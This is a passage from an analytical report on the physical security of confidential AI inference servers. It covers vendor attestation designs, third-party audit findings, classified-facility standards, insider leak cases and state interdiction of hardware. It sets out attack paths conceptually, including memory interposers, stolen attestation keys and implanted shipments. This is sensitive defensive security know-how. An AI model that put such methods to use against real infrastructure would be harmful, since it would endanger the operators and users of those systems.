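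Anderson and colleagues conclude that user data is at risk from outsiders or unexpected processing only if Google "as a whole organization" decides to expose it, and that Google unavoidably has this power. A chip's designer can add a hidden channel that leaks the data the chip processes. Fully homomorphic encryption lets hardware compute on data it cannot read, and other mathematical methods split the work among several companies so that none sees all the data. But Anderson and colleagues estimate that AI inference requires millions to billions of times more computation than these methods can practically handle.

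That argument is convincing for chip design but weaker for the handling of servers, where a company can reduce the need for trust at modest cost. If Google had an outside witness when servers join its fleet, as Apple does, it would still control its chips, but it would find it harder to admit an altered machine quietly.

The review took 100 person-days:

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Architecture of the whole system | 21 |
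| Encrypted sessions and attestation between components | 20 |
| Address-hiding relay, software log, limits on outgoing data, front-end code | 44 |
| Public summary | 15 |

That leaves 85 days for the review itself. Ten consultants did all of it remotely, so they inspected no servers or buildings. The scope also excluded phone apps and the confidential-computing platform based on AMD SEV-SNP. The AMD exclusion matters most here, because the front-end, orchestration and filtering servers all run in TEEs on general-purpose processors, the kind of hardware that memory interposers attack. The most notable findings concerned timing clues in the address-hiding relay, denial of service, and a weakness in the session protocol.

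Google calls the part of the system that runs the AI models the "Hardened TPU Platform". The name is a general assurance of physical security and doesn't specify which attacks the platform is supposed to withstand. Google publishes hashes of the service's programs in a ledger and plans to let outside experts inspect attestation evidence; both measures cover software. Google's public registry of TDX hosts identifies hardware, but it serves customers who rent confidential virtual machines.

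### The threats Meta names for WhatsApp

Meta is more explicit than Google about what an attacker might do to the hardware. Its white paper on WhatsApp Private Processing, in the edition dated October 2026, names two physical threats:

- **Physical host attacks.** Someone defeats the protections of a TEE, or presents a previously compromised server to users as legitimate.
- **Hardware supply-chain compromise.** A supplier delivers altered components, or insiders at a supplier misuse its signing keys to install malicious updates.

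Meta answers both, along with software attacks launched from the host, with the same list of measures. The list includes memory encryption, hardened software, host monitoring, the general assurance about physical security quoted earlier, and routing that stops an attacker from choosing whose data reaches a given server.

Some of these measures are weaker than they sound. Meta says it ensures that all memory is encrypted so that "DRAM cannot be inspected". This claim is accurate for cold-boot attacks but overstated for memory interposers. Meta's host monitoring records PCI device activity, so it might reveal a malicious expansion card, but not an interposer.

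Meta's most useful disclosure is about hardware identity. It logs the identities of its authorized hosts, and the certificates of their AMD processors, with Cloudflare. According to its paper, eligible researchers can audit the host identities. WhatsApp users can export a report of their own requests, which includes the attestation report and certificate chain of each server involved. Because each AMD certificate belongs to one chip, researchers who collected these reports from many users could check whether every chip in them appears in the log.

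Meta points out that the log isn't built on a Merkle tree, so researchers have to rely on Cloudflare not to remove entries.

### What Trail of Bits found

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review the system before launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025 and wrote the full report (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025). They assumed that Meta insiders with physical access might mount persistent attacks, but they did not attempt any physical tampering. Their conclusions about hardware come from analyzing the design and testing the software.

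Four of the high-severity findings concern hardware identity or what an attacker could do with a stolen key. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) is the source for most of the fixes below, and Meta's paper is the source for the GPU check.

| Weakness | What it allowed | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation was not tied to Meta's own machines | A genuine AMD server outside Meta's control could pass the phone's attestation check | Published the identities of authorized hosts in an outside log |
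| Attestation reports had no proof of freshness | An attacker who stole one report and its connection keys could reuse them indefinitely, from a server anywhere | Put a random number from the phone in every report |
| The phone believed the firmware version that the server claimed | A server with old firmware, from which researchers had already extracted keys, could pose as up to date | Made the phone check the version in AMD's signed certificate |
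| The AI servers did not verify the GPU's attestation | A dishonest host could attach a GPU that was not genuine or not in its protected mode | Made the virtual machine check the GPU at start-up and shut down if the check fails |

Of these weaknesses, the missing link to Meta's machines matters most for physical security, because an attacker could have attacked any other AMD server in the world instead. The GPU check has a similar limit. It confirms that NVIDIA made the GPU, but TEE.fail reports passing a comparable check with evidence from a GPU in another computer.

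By the end of the review, Meta had fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. It left the other eight open, all of low severity or informational, and gave reasons for each. It resolved six of the eight high-severity issues and partly resolved the other two. Those two were among three issues that covered the link to Meta's machines, GPU attestation, and outsiders' inability to rebuild Meta's software from source. The record therefore doesn't show that Meta had fully closed every hardware gap before launch.

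Two other high-severity findings describe attacks that were once easier for an insider than opening a server. Meta's virtual machines accepted settings and hardware descriptions from the host, and the attestation report covered neither. A dishonest administrator could have used the settings to load malicious code, or described a fake device that had access to the protected memory, and the report would still have looked correct. Meta now validates the settings, and its start-up software verifies the hardware descriptions.

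Hess and colleagues also recommended that Meta keep chain-of-custody documents for every processor it enrolls, confirm that each one is in its possession and inside a production server, and eventually let third parties verify these controls. They also advised tamper-evident protection for the servers. The identity log partly meets the first recommendation because it records which processors Meta accepts. Meta's 2026 list of measures against physical attack does not mention custody documents or tamper-evident enclosures.

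### NCC Group's second opinion

NCC Group spent 115 person-days reviewing the same service in the first half of 2025. In *Security and Privacy Assessment* (2025), Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues report 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and had not yet fixed the remaining one.

The open finding concerns the link between attestation and Meta's machines. Trail of Bits rated it high severity, while NCC Group rated its version low. The two firms seem to have had different attackers in mind. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that the phone also encrypts its traffic to a key held by Meta's gateway, so a completed connection shows that Meta's infrastructure was involved. This hinders a stranger with a second-hand server much more than the Meta insider whom Trail of Bits assumed, because the insider already works behind the gateway.

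NCC Group judged overall that hardware attacks were infeasible as long as the public logs include device identities. It based this partly on the tools, skill and time needed to extract secrets from AMD's security processor. However, such logs, like any registry of chips, don't protect the enrolled servers themselves.

The team also identified a tension in AMD's design before the 2025 bus attacks appeared. AMD encrypts memory on the assumption that an attacker can reach the memory chips, but it stores its table of page owners in the same chips, where the table is safe only if an attacker can't reach them. The two assumptions are compatible for a cold-boot attack but not for an attack on a running machine. Bakos Lang and colleagues noted that a determined attacker could build custom memory chips and edit the table.

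They also found a gap in AMD's certificates. AMD's revocation lists cover its intermediate keys but not individual chips, and a chip's certificate is valid for seven years. Someone who extracted the signing key from one of Meta's processors could therefore use that chip's certificate to pass as genuine hardware for years. Meta's own log can close this gap. Every three hours, Meta publishes a revocation list that covers all logged items, and the signature on each list expires after 24 hours. If phones require a logged identity for every host, Meta should be able to block a stolen key within about a day of noticing the theft.

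One of the accepted risks has become more important since the review. The virtual machine keeps the private key for its connections unencrypted in its own storage, which Meta accepted because the processor encrypts the whole virtual machine and the key is short-lived. TEE.fail weakened the first reason by recovering signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine. The second reason is now stronger, because Meta has since tied each certificate to a random number from one phone's request, so a stolen key is of little use for later connections.

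Meta names hardware supply chain attacks and physical tampering as threats, but neither outside review tested Meta's defenses against them. Bakos Lang and colleagues state that they did not consider supply chain attacks, and Trail of Bits did not test physical tampering.

### Microsoft and Amazon

The signed attestation evidence from Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS identifies the provider but does not show the server's physical condition. A confidential virtual machine on Azure runs on an Intel or AMD processor, so part of the evidence comes from a company that does not operate the data center. On AWS, Amazon designs the Nitro server platform, signs the evidence for enclaves that run on it and operates the data center. NCC Group's argument about Google's TPUs also applies here, because a customer has to trust the company that builds the hardware. Separating the chip maker from the operator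 makes it harder for them to collude secretly, but it does not help against a technician with an interposer.

### Published measures compared

"Not disclosed" in the table means that the company's documents described above do not mention the measure, though the company may still use it. Microsoft and Amazon both publish information about their hardware, but the table omits them because attestation signatures do not answer any of its questions.

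| Company | Component record | Imaging | Tamper sensor | Outside observer | Outside review of physical steps | Public hardware list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (its own PCC servers) | Factory inventory | High-resolution images at the factory | Tamper switch | Yes, when servers join the fleet | EY audits provisioning, but not the guards and doors at shared facilities | Not disclosed |
| Google | Attested hardware identities, checked against expected ones | Not disclosed | Boards designed to support signals at connectors | Not disclosed | None in NCC Group's remote review | Registry of TDX hosts |
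| Meta | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No physical tests by Trail of Bits, and no hardware supply-chain review by NCC Group | Host identities and chip certificates in Cloudflare's log |

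## Commercial halls and classified government cloud regions

The measures that Apple, Google and Meta publish all depend on a guarded building, because a tamper switch is of little use if a stranger can reach the server and hold the switch down. Commercial operators guard their buildings in similar ways. The US government has stricter rules for rooms that hold classified information, and since 2014 cloud companies have run regions (groups of data centers that work as one unit) under those rules.

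### The commercial baseline

At a typical large data center, a visitor passes a fence, a guarded gate, a reception desk and a small passage whose two doors never open at the same time. Staff open the doors with a badge and often a fingerprint or iris scan. Cameras cover the entrances and usually the aisles, and an employee escorts each visitor.

Many cloud companies also rent space in shared buildings, as Apple does for some of its Private Cloud Compute servers. Each tenant's racks stand in a locked cage, usually of steel mesh, and the landlord's guards control the doors outside it. Landlords often sell a service called remote hands, in which their technicians replace cables or parts for a tenant whose staff are far away. These technicians have a legitimate reason to open the tenant's servers, although the tenant didn't hire them.

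When a drive fails or wears out, the operator overwrites it or deletes its encryption key, and many operators also shred it. A customer who wants the processor's attestation secret destroyed has to ask the operator to shred the processor too.

Several standard audits cover these controls, but most pay little attention to whether anyone has tampered with a server.

| Audit | What it covers in the building | Tampering with servers |
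|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, the detailed and confidential counterpart of SOC 3 | Who can enter, and whether data is unreadable before equipment leaves | Only if the company lists such a control |
| ISO 27001, an international security standard | Entry, monitoring, maintenance and disposal, among 14 physical controls | No specific control |
| PCI DSS, for companies that handle payment cards | Entry, visitors, and three months of camera or door records | Inspections of card terminals, not servers |
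| FedRAMP High, for US government cloud services | Entry, visitors, monitoring and deliveries | A tamper-protection program, and inspection of selected components |

FedRAMP High takes its controls from NIST's catalogue, which does not specify which components to inspect or how often. A provider could meet the requirement by inspecting only a narrow selection of components.

Auditors also work from samples. Suppose an operator is late in canceling 2 percent of departing employees' badges, and the auditor examines 25 departures. The chance that the sample includes no late cancellations is 0.98²⁵, or about 60 percent.

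### Rooms for classified information

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that people may see only with a security clearance and a further specific approval. The rooms that hold it are called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), which requires all SCIFs to meet uniform physical and technical standards. An accrediting official approves each room and can suspend or revoke the approval.

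The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) requires a construction security plan that the accrediting official must approve before anyone awards the building contract. Inside the United States, American companies should do the work with US citizens, though they may also use permanent residents. The official must ensure extra precautions whenever non-citizens, including permanent residents, take part. The plan can include identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections.

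The suggested standard wall is ordinary construction, with three layers of wallboard on studs and sound-deadening material between them. Rooms that keep classified material outside safes and have no outer layer of security, such as a fenced compound, also need metal mesh or plywood in the walls. A hall of running servers presumably counts as storage outside a safe.

Alarms and cleared people provide most of the protection. An unoccupied SCIF must have a working intrusion alarm, and guards must respond within 15 minutes, or within five if material is outside safes and the room has no outer layer of security. An intruder might install a DDRop interposer in that time, since it takes only minutes. But staff must treat every alarm as an unauthorized entry until they resolve it, and a cleared person must inspect the room before resetting the system. Staff would therefore be warned of the break-in,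 although the inspection rule doesn't mention opening the servers.

The requirements for room alarms are much stricter than the usual practice for server lids.

| | SCIF room alarm | Server lid switch |
|---|---|---|
| After an alarm | A cleared person resets it after an inspection, and automatic reset is forbidden | On some servers the status returns to normal when the lid closes |
| Failed sensor | Immediate and continuous alarm | A cut wire can go unnoticed in some designs |
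| Power failure | 24 hours of backup power | A coin battery on some models |
| False alarms | No more than one per 30 days in each alarm zone | No common limit |
| Testing | Every six months, plus a test of each tamper sensor at installation | Up to the operator |

An operator could adopt most of the left-hand column for its servers by changing settings and procedures, but the false-alarm limit would be hard to meet. If 1 percent of lid switches raise one false alarm a year, a hall of 5,000 servers will have about four false alarms every 30 days.

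### People, devices and cameras

If no cleared person watches the entrance, an automated system has to check two of three things: a badge, a PIN and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. It may admit an unauthorized person no more than once in 10,000 attempts and may reject an authorized one no more than once in 1,000. Uncleared technicians who work on unclassified telecommunications equipment need an escort who is "technically knowledgeable". That requirement matters for server repairs too, because an escort who can't recognize an interposer can only make sure the technician stays in the permitted area.

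The rules for electronic devices depend mainly on whether a device can record or transmit:

- **Low risk:** calculators and receive-only radios, which the official can admit without precautions.
- **Medium risk:** devices whose recording or transmitting features can be physically disabled, such as voice-only phones.
- **High risk:** smartphones, cameras and Bluetooth devices, which need more extensive precautions and a valid official purpose.

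These categories address an adversary who wants to carry information out. An interposer that only drops memory writes does not record or transmit in the usual sense, and someone could bring it in with a box of spare memory modules. The specification seems to leave package inspections to each site's procedures, so the chance of finding the interposer depends on the site.

A SCIF may also have less camera coverage than a commercial hall. Its alarm system can't include video without countermeasures and official approval, and a camera that monitors the entrance has to be outside the room. Photography inside is restricted, though a site can authorize it for official purposes. An operator would therefore need permission to film every server repair or photograph boards for comparison with a golden reference.

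The accrediting official must review a SCIF at least every five years, and the site's security officer inspects it annually. If both inspections could detect a tampered server, a breach that began at a random time would last six months on average before the next annual inspection. The government also runs specialist searches for hidden surveillance devices, but the specification doesn't require them on a fixed schedule for sites inside the United States.

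### Building materials and chain of custody

The strictest custody rules in the specification cover construction materials for SCIFs outside the United States. For materials that staff can't inspect, they work as follows:

1. Cleared US citizens can buy locally by choosing from shelf stock at several suppliers, without warning the supplier or mentioning the SCIF.
2. An approved courier accompanies the shipment around the clock, or a tamper-detecting container protects it.
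3. If the courier loses either custody or sight of the shipment, if the container shows tampering, or if it departs unacceptably from its planned route, staff have to treat the material as compromised.
4. Nobody may use compromised material in the SCIF, even if tampering is only suspected.

An operator could apply the same rules to servers, including the last two for any machine with an unexplained gap in custody. Random purchasing would also make spare memory modules harder to target, but the operator would lose the manufacturer's direct shipping records, so it would have to choose between the two protections.

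Rooms can lose their status in a similar way. According to ODNI's *ICS 705-2*, a SCIF that has lost its accreditation can regain it under its original standards only once, after an inspection, and only if it has been unaccredited for less than a year and controlled at the Secret level throughout.

### Defense Department cloud levels

The US Defense Department sorts cloud services into impact levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) assesses providers and grants provisional authorizations, which military customers can rely on when they approve their own systems.

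Under the main physical rule for Level 6, given in STIG Viewer's *V-259887* (2025), information "must be stored and processed in a dedicated cloud infrastructure located in facilities approved" for classified work. A locked cage in an ordinary shared hall would not be enough. Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6* concludes that a dedicated site of this kind can't count as a commercial cloud. By contrast, ITPro's *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval* reports that AWS customers can keep information marked NATO Restricted, a much lower classification, in any ordinary AWS region in a NATO member country.

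The assessment firm Schellman says that Levels 5 and 6 start from FedRAMP High and add controls for national security systems. Level 6 providers therefore inherit the requirements for tamper protection and component inspection. The department can also run its own penetration tests (authorized attacks) on Level 6 systems, from inside and outside.

DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) excludes work classified above Secret. Top Secret regions are subject to other rules, including Directive 705 for the rooms and Directive 503 for the information systems.

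Level 5 is weaker than its name might suggest. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems at Levels 4 and 5. American "digital escorts" entered the commands, but some lacked the skill to judge them. Microsoft then said it had stopped using China-based engineers for this work. According to InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a newer release of the provider requirements has more extensive rules on personnel and access, and providers don't fully control the background investigations and facility clearances they need.

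### The regions in operation

| Service | Dates | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Top Secret | First region in 2014, second in 2021 | Top Secret |
| AWS Secret | First region in 2017, second in 2025 | Secret |
| Azure Government Secret | Three regions by December 2020 | Impact Level 6 |
| Azure Government Top Secret | General availability in August 2021 | Top Secret |
| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Authorization announced in April 2024 | Secret and Top Secret |

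Google's air-gapped product, which runs without a connection to the internet or to Google, differs from the others because customers can install it in their own buildings. Its physical security therefore depends on who runs the room. Google's ordinary cloud regions have a Level 5 authorization (Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*). Microsoft's similarly named Azure Enclave isolates workloads through software and network settings. Microsoft was still seeking approval for it at Levels 4 to 6 when MeriTalk covered its release (*Microsoft Launches Azure Enclave for Sensitive Government Cloud Workloads*).

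In November 2025, Amazon announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for government customers, with construction starting in 2026. The plans would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. GovCloud is for unclassified work, and Amazon doesn't say how much of the new capacity will be classified. If each AI chip used 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.3 gigawatts would power about 870,000 chips, or about 108,000 servers with eight chips each. Inspecting those servers would be as big a job as inspecting a large commercial fleet.

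Three projects announced in the summer of 2026 brought new users into classified clouds:

- The agency that maintains US nuclear weapons opened an AWS environment for Secret/Restricted Data, the category for nuclear weapons information (NNSA (2026)). According to MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data*, it connects the agency's laboratories, plants and production sites.
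- AWS opened its Secret regions to private defense contractors with a Level 6 authorization. Northrop Grumman was the first to use the service, according to MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives*.
- CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, plans to run its platform in data centers with SCIF accreditation, while the contractor Leidos supports the accreditation work (ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions*).

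Isolation makes several of the attacks on confidential computing harder. Someone with a stolen attestation key and a server in a basement can forge a report, but he has no network path to a customer inside the region. An attacker also can't take over the host software from the internet and combine that with an accomplice's physical access to carry out one of the published bus attacks. But isolation means staff have to carry in updated lists of revoked keys. If they do so once a month, a verifier inside the region could keep accepting a revoked key for weeks.

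### Cost, build time and the practical upper bound

Public figures give only a rough idea of what classified regions cost. In 2013, the CIA awarded Amazon a ten-year contract worth up to $600 million, and the first Top Secret region opened the following year. In 2024, Australia committed at least A$2 billion over a decade to a Top Secret cloud that AWS would build, with three data centers due to operate by 2027. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had spent 18 months preparing an isolated version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies, including work on an existing supercomputer.

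Amazon's 2025 plan comes to about $38 billion per gigawatt if it spends the full $50 billion. That figure includes chips and unclassified sites, so it can't be used to calculate the extra cost of a classified hall. None of the other figures separates the cost of security from the cost of computers either.

Classified government cloud regions are a practical upper bound on physical security for commercial operators because going further would mean handing the building over to the government. The company already dedicates the hardware, isolates the network, uses cleared staff and admits government inspectors. It can't speed up the government's background investigations, so the need for cleared staff also limits how fast it can expand. Most commercial customers would have little use for such a region, and many would object to giving a government the right to inspect it.

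Classified regions add protection mostly around the server rather than inside it. They may contain the same processors and memory modules as commercial regions, and memory encryption works no better inside a SCIF.

### Why server-level measures remain unpublished

Amazon's announcement lists dates, capacity and services but doesn't mention seals, lid switches or board images. Providers may use all of these in their classified regions, but the public has no way to know.

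There are good reasons for the secrecy. The specification restricts alarm drawings and construction plans, and the link between a SCIF's location and its threat rating is normally classified. A description of how staff inspect servers would help an attacker design an implant that passes inspection. The provider also has little commercial reason to publish, because its customer can send inspectors and read the security plan.

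Outsiders therefore can't use these regions as a model for server inspection. A foreign government or an ordinary cloud customer can read the rules for the room, including the spacing of the screws in the wall, but can't find out how often anyone looks underneath a memory module.

### Insiders in guarded rooms

People with clearances have repeatedly taken secrets out of facilities like these. The table lists five US cases from court records and official investigations.

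| Person | Position | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning | Army analyst in Iraq | Copied hundreds of thousands of documents, some onto a disc labeled as music, by 2010 | An online acquaintance reported her |
| Edward Snowden | NSA contractor in Hawaii | Copied a large number of files by 2013 | Newspapers published some of them |
| Harold Martin | Contractor at several agencies | Took home about 50 terabytes over two decades, by prosecutors' estimate | Investigators searched his home in 2016 |
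| Joshua Schulte | CIA software engineer | Copied hacking tools from an isolated network in 2016 | WikiLeaks published them in 2017 |
| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard technician | Took out documents and posted them in a chat group in 2022 and 2023 | The posts spread online |

The public record does not show that a door search or a room alarm exposed the theft in any of these cases. The CIA's review of the Schulte case concluded that the agency might still not have known about the theft if he had given the tools to another state instead of publishing them.

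The Teixeira case is closest to the problem of a technician in a server hall. The Air Force inspector general found that night-shift staff sometimes spent hours alone in parts of the facility on maintenance checks. Colleagues had noticed Teixeira looking at intelligence he didn't need, and once saw him writing on a sticky note, but supervisors did not report the full extent of his conduct. A 256-bit private attestation key would fit on such a note, since it is 64 characters in hexadecimal.

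All five people copied information, and none is known to have altered a server. Their cases show that clearances and guarded rooms fail to stop some insiders, but they are only indirect evidence about hardware tampering. Fitting an interposer is also harder than copying files.

After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA introduced a two-person rule for system administrators, so that nobody could copy data alone. The rule should help with servers too. Suppose one cleared technician in 10,000 would tamper with a machine, and a site employs 1,000. The chance that the site has at least one such person is

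1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent,

but the chance that it has two or more is only about 0.5 percent. Even a site with two would be safe most of the time if it assigned partners at random.

The calculation assumes that technicians decide independently, which wouldn't be true if someone recruited both members of a pair. It also assumes that sites follow the rule and that partners watch each other. In 2016, three years after the Snowden leaks, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA was still not consistently securing the server racks in its data centers and machine rooms.

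## What state attackers can do against these controls

As far as the public record shows, the insiders who took secrets out of classified facilities did so without a government directing them. An intelligence service can add money, trained staff and legal powers to the same kind of access. It can also reach servers before they arrive at the data center.

### A scale of attackers

RAND, a US research organization, sorts attackers' operations into a scale of five "operational capacity" (OC) categories in its 2024 report on protecting AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The figures below are rough upper limits for one operation.

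| Category | People | Time | Budget | Other resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Own attack tools |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's access |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, including spies and people trained in break-ins | A year | $10 million | Legal cover and intercepted communications |
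| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with knowledge years ahead of the public | Years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

OC4 covers the routine work of leading state agencies, and OC5 covers their few highest priorities. The newest memory interposer costs under $200, which fits within an OC1 budget. Getting it into the right server unnoticed is harder, and a state's extra resources mainly help with that.

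*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect research ideas, reuses the scale unchanged. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for Security Level 5, which is meant to stop OC5 operations.

RAND's estimates of what each category of attacker can do are less certain for states than for criminals. The experts it interviewed disagreed most about physical, supply-chain and human methods, which matter most here. Many of those with national security backgrounds said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the documented cases below show the minimum that states can do.

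### Interdiction of network equipment

In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal newsletter from the files that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010) describes how the agency altered servers and routers on their way to foreign targets:

1. The agency intercepts the shipment.
2. It diverts the equipment to a secret location.
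3. Staff install "beacon implants", which later contact the agency over the network.
4. They repackage the equipment and return it to its original route.

The newsletter ranks these operations among the most productive carried out by the unit that ran them. In one case, an implant called back after several months, and the agency used it to explore the target's network.

One photograph shows staff with a box bearing Cisco's logo, as Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* pointed out. But Cisco concluded in its *Customer Recommendations* that the document gave no information about specific Cisco products or implant techniques. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a component check or an X-ray would have caught the implants. The public learned of the practice through a leak, and there is no public account of a customer finding one of these devices by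 inspection.

### Insiders, suppliers and legal orders

RAND's list of 38 attack types includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the target. Participants in the 2026 study's workshop consistently ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat, but they were asked about research ideas, which are easier to leak than data on a server. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, whose officials wanted information about Twitter users.

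States have also gone beyond pressuring suppliers. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. For decades the company sold governments machines whose encryption the two agencies could break. Comparing such a machine with the manufacturer's own reference would not have revealed the weakness, because the two would have matched.

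A state can legally compel a provider to cooperate instead of deceiving it. In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, to hand over the private keys that protected all its users' connections, although investigators were interested in only one account. The owner closed the service and at first could not legally explain why. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker, and it warns that companies will have a much harder time where the local intelligence services have a history of operating domestically.

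### The dispute over Supermicro boards

Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 report is the best-known claim that a state altered servers in large numbers. It alleged that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on motherboards made by the American server company Supermicro. Bloomberg had 17 sources and alleged more than 30 targets, according to SecurityWeek's *UK, US Security Agencies Deny Investigating Chinese Spy Chips*. According to passages quoted by HSToday, three senior insiders at Apple said the company had found malicious chips on Supermicro boards in 2015.

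Apple replied that it had never found malicious chips or "hardware manipulations" in any server. Amazon and Supermicro also denied the report, and China rejected the accusation. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies' statements, according to MacRumors' *Department of Homeland Security Has 'No Reason to Doubt' Apple's Denial* (2018), but this did not establish that anyone had examined the boards. Supermicro then paid an outside firm to examine them, and ITPro's *Supermicro finds no evidence of China spy chip infiltration* reports that the firm found no malicious chips.

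Bloomberg published a longer version in February 2021. According to Data Center Dynamics, it alleged that the Defense Department had found thousands of its servers sending network data to China in 2010, that Intel had suffered a similar incident in 2014, and that the FBI had opened an investigation in 2012. Supermicro (2021) called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and said that no government agency had ever contacted it about such investigations. It also quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm that the incident Bloomberg had asked about ever occurred.

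Informed readers disagreed. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, criticized Bloomberg's reliance on anonymous and secondhand sources and asked why no alleged chip had turned up in public. The security expert Bruce Schneier had dismissed the 2018 story because he thought a mass implant would have produced a photograph by then, but in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* he wrote that he seemed to have been wrong. He added in a comment that he knew the Defense Department considered the threat real and was funding research into defenses.

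Bloomberg had not retracted either story when Hackett wrote, and no altered board appears to have surfaced since. Schneier's original objection still seems the best argument against the claim that agents altered boards on a large scale, because dozens of organizations would have held physical evidence. It applies much less to a few altered servers. Hackaday (2019) reports that the security researcher Trammell Hudson similarly thought Supermicro's manufacturing was probably not compromised, but noted that government agencies do intercept and modify individual shipments.

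### How each control would fare

The table applies three of the documented methods to the controls. Its entries are inferences from how each control works, because no documented operation is known to have faced all of these controls.

| Control | Server intercepted in transit | Recruited technician | Supplier working for a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component record | Exposes altered firmware, but probably not an interposer | Exposes an unrecorded swap if the new serial number differs | Unlikely to expose anything |
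| Board imaging | Likely to expose an implant that is still there | Exposes one only if someone takes new images after the repair | Needs a reference from outside the supplier, and misses changes inside chips |
| Tamper switch | May expose the opening | Records an opening that a repair ticket explains | Unlikely to expose anything |
| Proof of location | Unlikely to expose anything | Exposes a server moved elsewhere if the provider updates its list | Unlikely to expose anything |
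| Provisioning ceremony | Depends on the records it checks | Stops the technician from certifying a machine alone | Unlikely to expose anything |
| Guarded hall | Unlikely to expose anything | May expose tampering if a competent partner is watching | Unlikely to expose anything |

Auditors can use component records to catch careless changes to firmware. NCC Group noted in its analysis of the Supermicro story that an auditor can find altered controller firmware by removing the flash chip and comparing its contents. A printed serial number gives much less assurance. Fortune (2026) describes US allegations that smugglers passed a government audit by using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers. The main defendant has pleaded not guilty.

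Imaging on arrival is the most promising check against interdiction, if the agency's implant is still in the server and the reference images were not shipped with it. Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using radiography, material analysis and electrical tests. They also want buyers to test a sample of AI accelerators to confirm that their security features work. But they warn that anyone who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection.

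Seals are a weak defense against state attackers. Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers* quotes Greenwald's account that the NSA repackaged devices "with a factory seal". A battery-backed switch is harder to defeat because the agency has to restore an electronic record as well as a sticker. It has a good chance of doing so if it can study the same server model in advance or knows of an unpublished flaw in the management controller.

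Proof of location does not protect against an agency that copies a processor's attestation key during shipping. If the provider then adds the server to its public list, it vouches for a processor whose key is already stolen.

Apple's three-team ceremony would stop a single recruited insider, but not a state that had falsified the records beforehand. The guarded hall has a similar gap because guards admit deliveries and authorized repair staff. Thiergart and colleagues would let only people in their highest vetting tier enter sensitive rooms without an escort, and would require them to work in pairs. They leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough against OC5 without government help.

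A legal order to the provider defeats most of these controls at once, because the provider runs them. The provider can keep the records consistent, suppress an alarm and certify the machine it was told to certify. Only a check by someone other than the provider could expose this.

### Altering one machine and altering many

Published controls mostly make it expensive and risky to alter many servers. They give much less assurance that nobody has altered a single server. Suppose they raise the cost of altering a server to $1 million, and each alteration independently has a 10 percent chance of being exposed. The chance that *n* altered servers all go unnoticed is then 0.9ⁿ.

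| Attacker | Servers it can afford | Chance that none is discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Any state, altering one server | 1 | 90 percent |
| OC4, spending its full $10 million | 10 | 35 percent |
| OC5, spending its full $1 billion | 1,000 | Practically zero |

The need for secrecy limits the most powerful attacker long before money does, but that attacker would usually succeed against a single server. A state can also make repeated attempts. According to the definition that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a provider stopped 95 percent of attempts and a state made 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

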